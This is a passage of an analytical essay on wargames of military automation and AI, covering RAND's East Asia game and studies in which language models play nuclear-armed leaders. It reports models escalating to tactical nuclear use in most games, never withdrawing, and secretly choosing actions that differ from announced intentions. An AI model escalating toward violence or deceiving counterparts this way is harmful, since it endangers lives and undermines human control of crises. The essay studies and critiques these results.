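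The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon stronger than a real one would probably be. A single hack would be unlikely to shut down a network with several independent routes. Schneider and colleagues recommend building such networks, mainly to make an attacker less confident.

### The blockade that puzzled the Americans

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the think tank RAND, reports the results of a game used to study automation in a conventional war. The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all of them had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate just as fast.

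According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, the United States opened the game with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for advising commanders. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The Americans and Japanese then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fire without human approval. China watched the exercises but took no other action.

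China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the Americans, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game ended, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

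RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The sequence of moves better supports two other explanations. The Americans could not work out the purpose of a blockade that software had designed, and China may have seen little risk in attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft. The allies themselves decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable before they sank the crewed submarine. The allied missile defences, which had the clearest authority to fire by themselves, did not widen the war.

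*Wargame of Drones*, an article on remotely piloted aircraft, argues that uncrewed weapons can help keep a crisis from spreading because governments can use them without risking their own people. This may be consistent with the RAND game. Losing a drone may provoke less anger than losing a pilot, but if both sides therefore attack drones more freely, they have more incidents to manage. In the RAND game, the restraint lasted until people died, and Wong said "it was a different game after that."

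RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and most of the equipment in the field is uncrewed. It considered the most dangerous arrangement to be one in which machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. The allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second, but the allies spent much of the game reacting to China. A government that fears losing the initiative might therefore adopt the more dangerous arrangement.

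RAND described the study as exploratory, recommended further games, and did not estimate how likely such a war was. It played only one game, which could have produced an outcome that would occur in 5 percent of games. The autonomous systems were also imaginary, so their behaviour depended on what the designers and players thought such machines would do.

Requiring a human to give the final order to fire may not be enough to prevent escalation. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing one of China's top military officers in a more recent game. The players adopted an AI system that could choose a response to an American attack. It had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat, so they required their own approval before it fired. The crisis worsened anyway. This is one journalist's experience of one game, but it fits the evidence from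 Patriot crews that human approval can be a weak safeguard.

None of these games tested what a weapon does after its own link fails. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) came closer in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, which adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles under rules that included jamming. But the battles were between company-sized American and Russian units, and a game on that scale cannot show whether a government would widen a war in response to a mistaken shot.

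### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also had language models play national leaders. These games test what a model chooses when given a description of the crisis and time to reason about it, not how a drone or missile battery responds to losing its headquarters.

Rivera and colleagues ran a well-known early war game with language models in 2024. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) describes an experiment, apparently the same one, that placed five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in fictional crises resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine or China's threat to Taiwan. Almost all of them tended to escalate aggressively, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

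*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts. The players advised an American president on rules of engagement after a carrier group met a large number of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. According to a later summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed.

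In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents and unauthorised acts, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, without telling the opponent about the change.

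*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 war games (95 percent), and that strategic nuclear threats occurred in 16 (76 percent). Strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to give way or withdraw, even when losing. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

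It is tempting to set this 95 percent against the 9 percent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the cyber experiment. However, the human teams made one plan for the second scenario, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two leaders choosing on each turn. If each of those 31 or so choices had carried an independent 9 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would have been

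1 − 0.91³¹, or about 95 percent.

The length of the games could account for the whole difference between the two figures, although real choices in a crisis are not independent and the models may well be more aggressive than people.

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie, both specialists in nuclear war gaming, suspect that the cause is the text the models are trained on. Writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and covers ending a war or accepting defeat much less. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and a model learns from those statements rather than from the private doubts behind them.

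League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the rules of the game may cause the escalation. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which the models set their own goals and could describe any move they liked. The two sides carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

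They ran each version only a few times and could not separate the effect of the goals from that of the free choice of moves. Payne's results partly support them, since deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against other models without a deadline and 75 percent with one. It was generally passive without a deadline but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons with one. The training texts were the same in both cases, so they alone cannot explain the change, although they may explain why a model under pressure turns to nuclear weapons rather than to compromise.

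A less aggressive model may not be safer. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI team each played the American side in a crisis over Taiwan. The human team chose not to defend the small islands of Kinmen and Matsu, but it escorted ships through China's blockade and told Beijing that its attack on an American satellite was an act of war. China backed down. The AI team acted more cautiously, and China invaded Taiwan. One comparison proves little about AI or China, but it illustrates a problem with judging players only by how many violent moves they make.

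### What players know and what designers choose

People in a war game know that nobody will die. They may take risks that they would refuse in office, or show restraint because colleagues are watching. League and Dawson think human-played games also create a strong, unrealistic bias toward action. This matters particularly for pre-delegation, because a unit that has lost contact often does best to wait for the link to return, which is dull for players.

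Designers also write scenarios to produce a crisis. Schneider and colleagues' second scenario began with an invasion and a nuclear threat, and 81 percent of the games included a nuclear alert, so that figure does not predict how often a real dispute would lead to one. The differences between their groups are better evidence, because all the teams faced the same invasion and were randomly assigned to have the cyber weapon or not.

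The options offered to players also influence the results. The human teams wrote a plan and chose from a list of 16 actions, while Payne's models chose from a menu of 30. Players can pick a listed option without having to think of it themselves, and they may never consider one that is missing. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against studying deterrence or the control of escalation with games designed to simulate combat, because political questions require different information. For example, a game may have accurate missile ranges but no information about how far Xi Jinping trusts his officers.

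Language models make it easy to repeat a war game hundreds of times, but repetition does not remove a bias that every copy of the model shares. League and Dawson compare this to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In their Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened before. A model that reproduces history this way could give consistent results across a thousand runs and still be a poor guide to a new kind of crisis.

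Human players in separate games used delegation or automation as a signal, which is one of the few findings these games share. RAND's players changed the autonomous settings of their weapons to show resolve, and some of Schneider and colleagues' teams wanted the enemy to hear about their dead hand. North Korea's published law suggests that real governments think this way too. The evidence that such signals work is much weaker, because the cyber teams had no opponent to deter and China's players only observed the allies' automatic missile defences.

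Other claims have narrower support. Only Schneider and colleagues' experiment provides evidence from games that a threat to nuclear command leads to pre-delegation, and the claim that machine speed causes inadvertent escalation rests on one RAND game. Language models were more aggressive in several studies, but not in the National Security Institute's game or League and Dawson's first two versions.

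A more direct test of pre-delegation would need two live teams, with separate players as the commanders who lose contact with their leaders. Contact would sometimes fail because of an attack and sometimes because of an ordinary fault. The commanders would have only their written instructions and what they could observe locally. If they ordered a launch, an umpire would carry it out before their leaders could explain any mistake to the other side.
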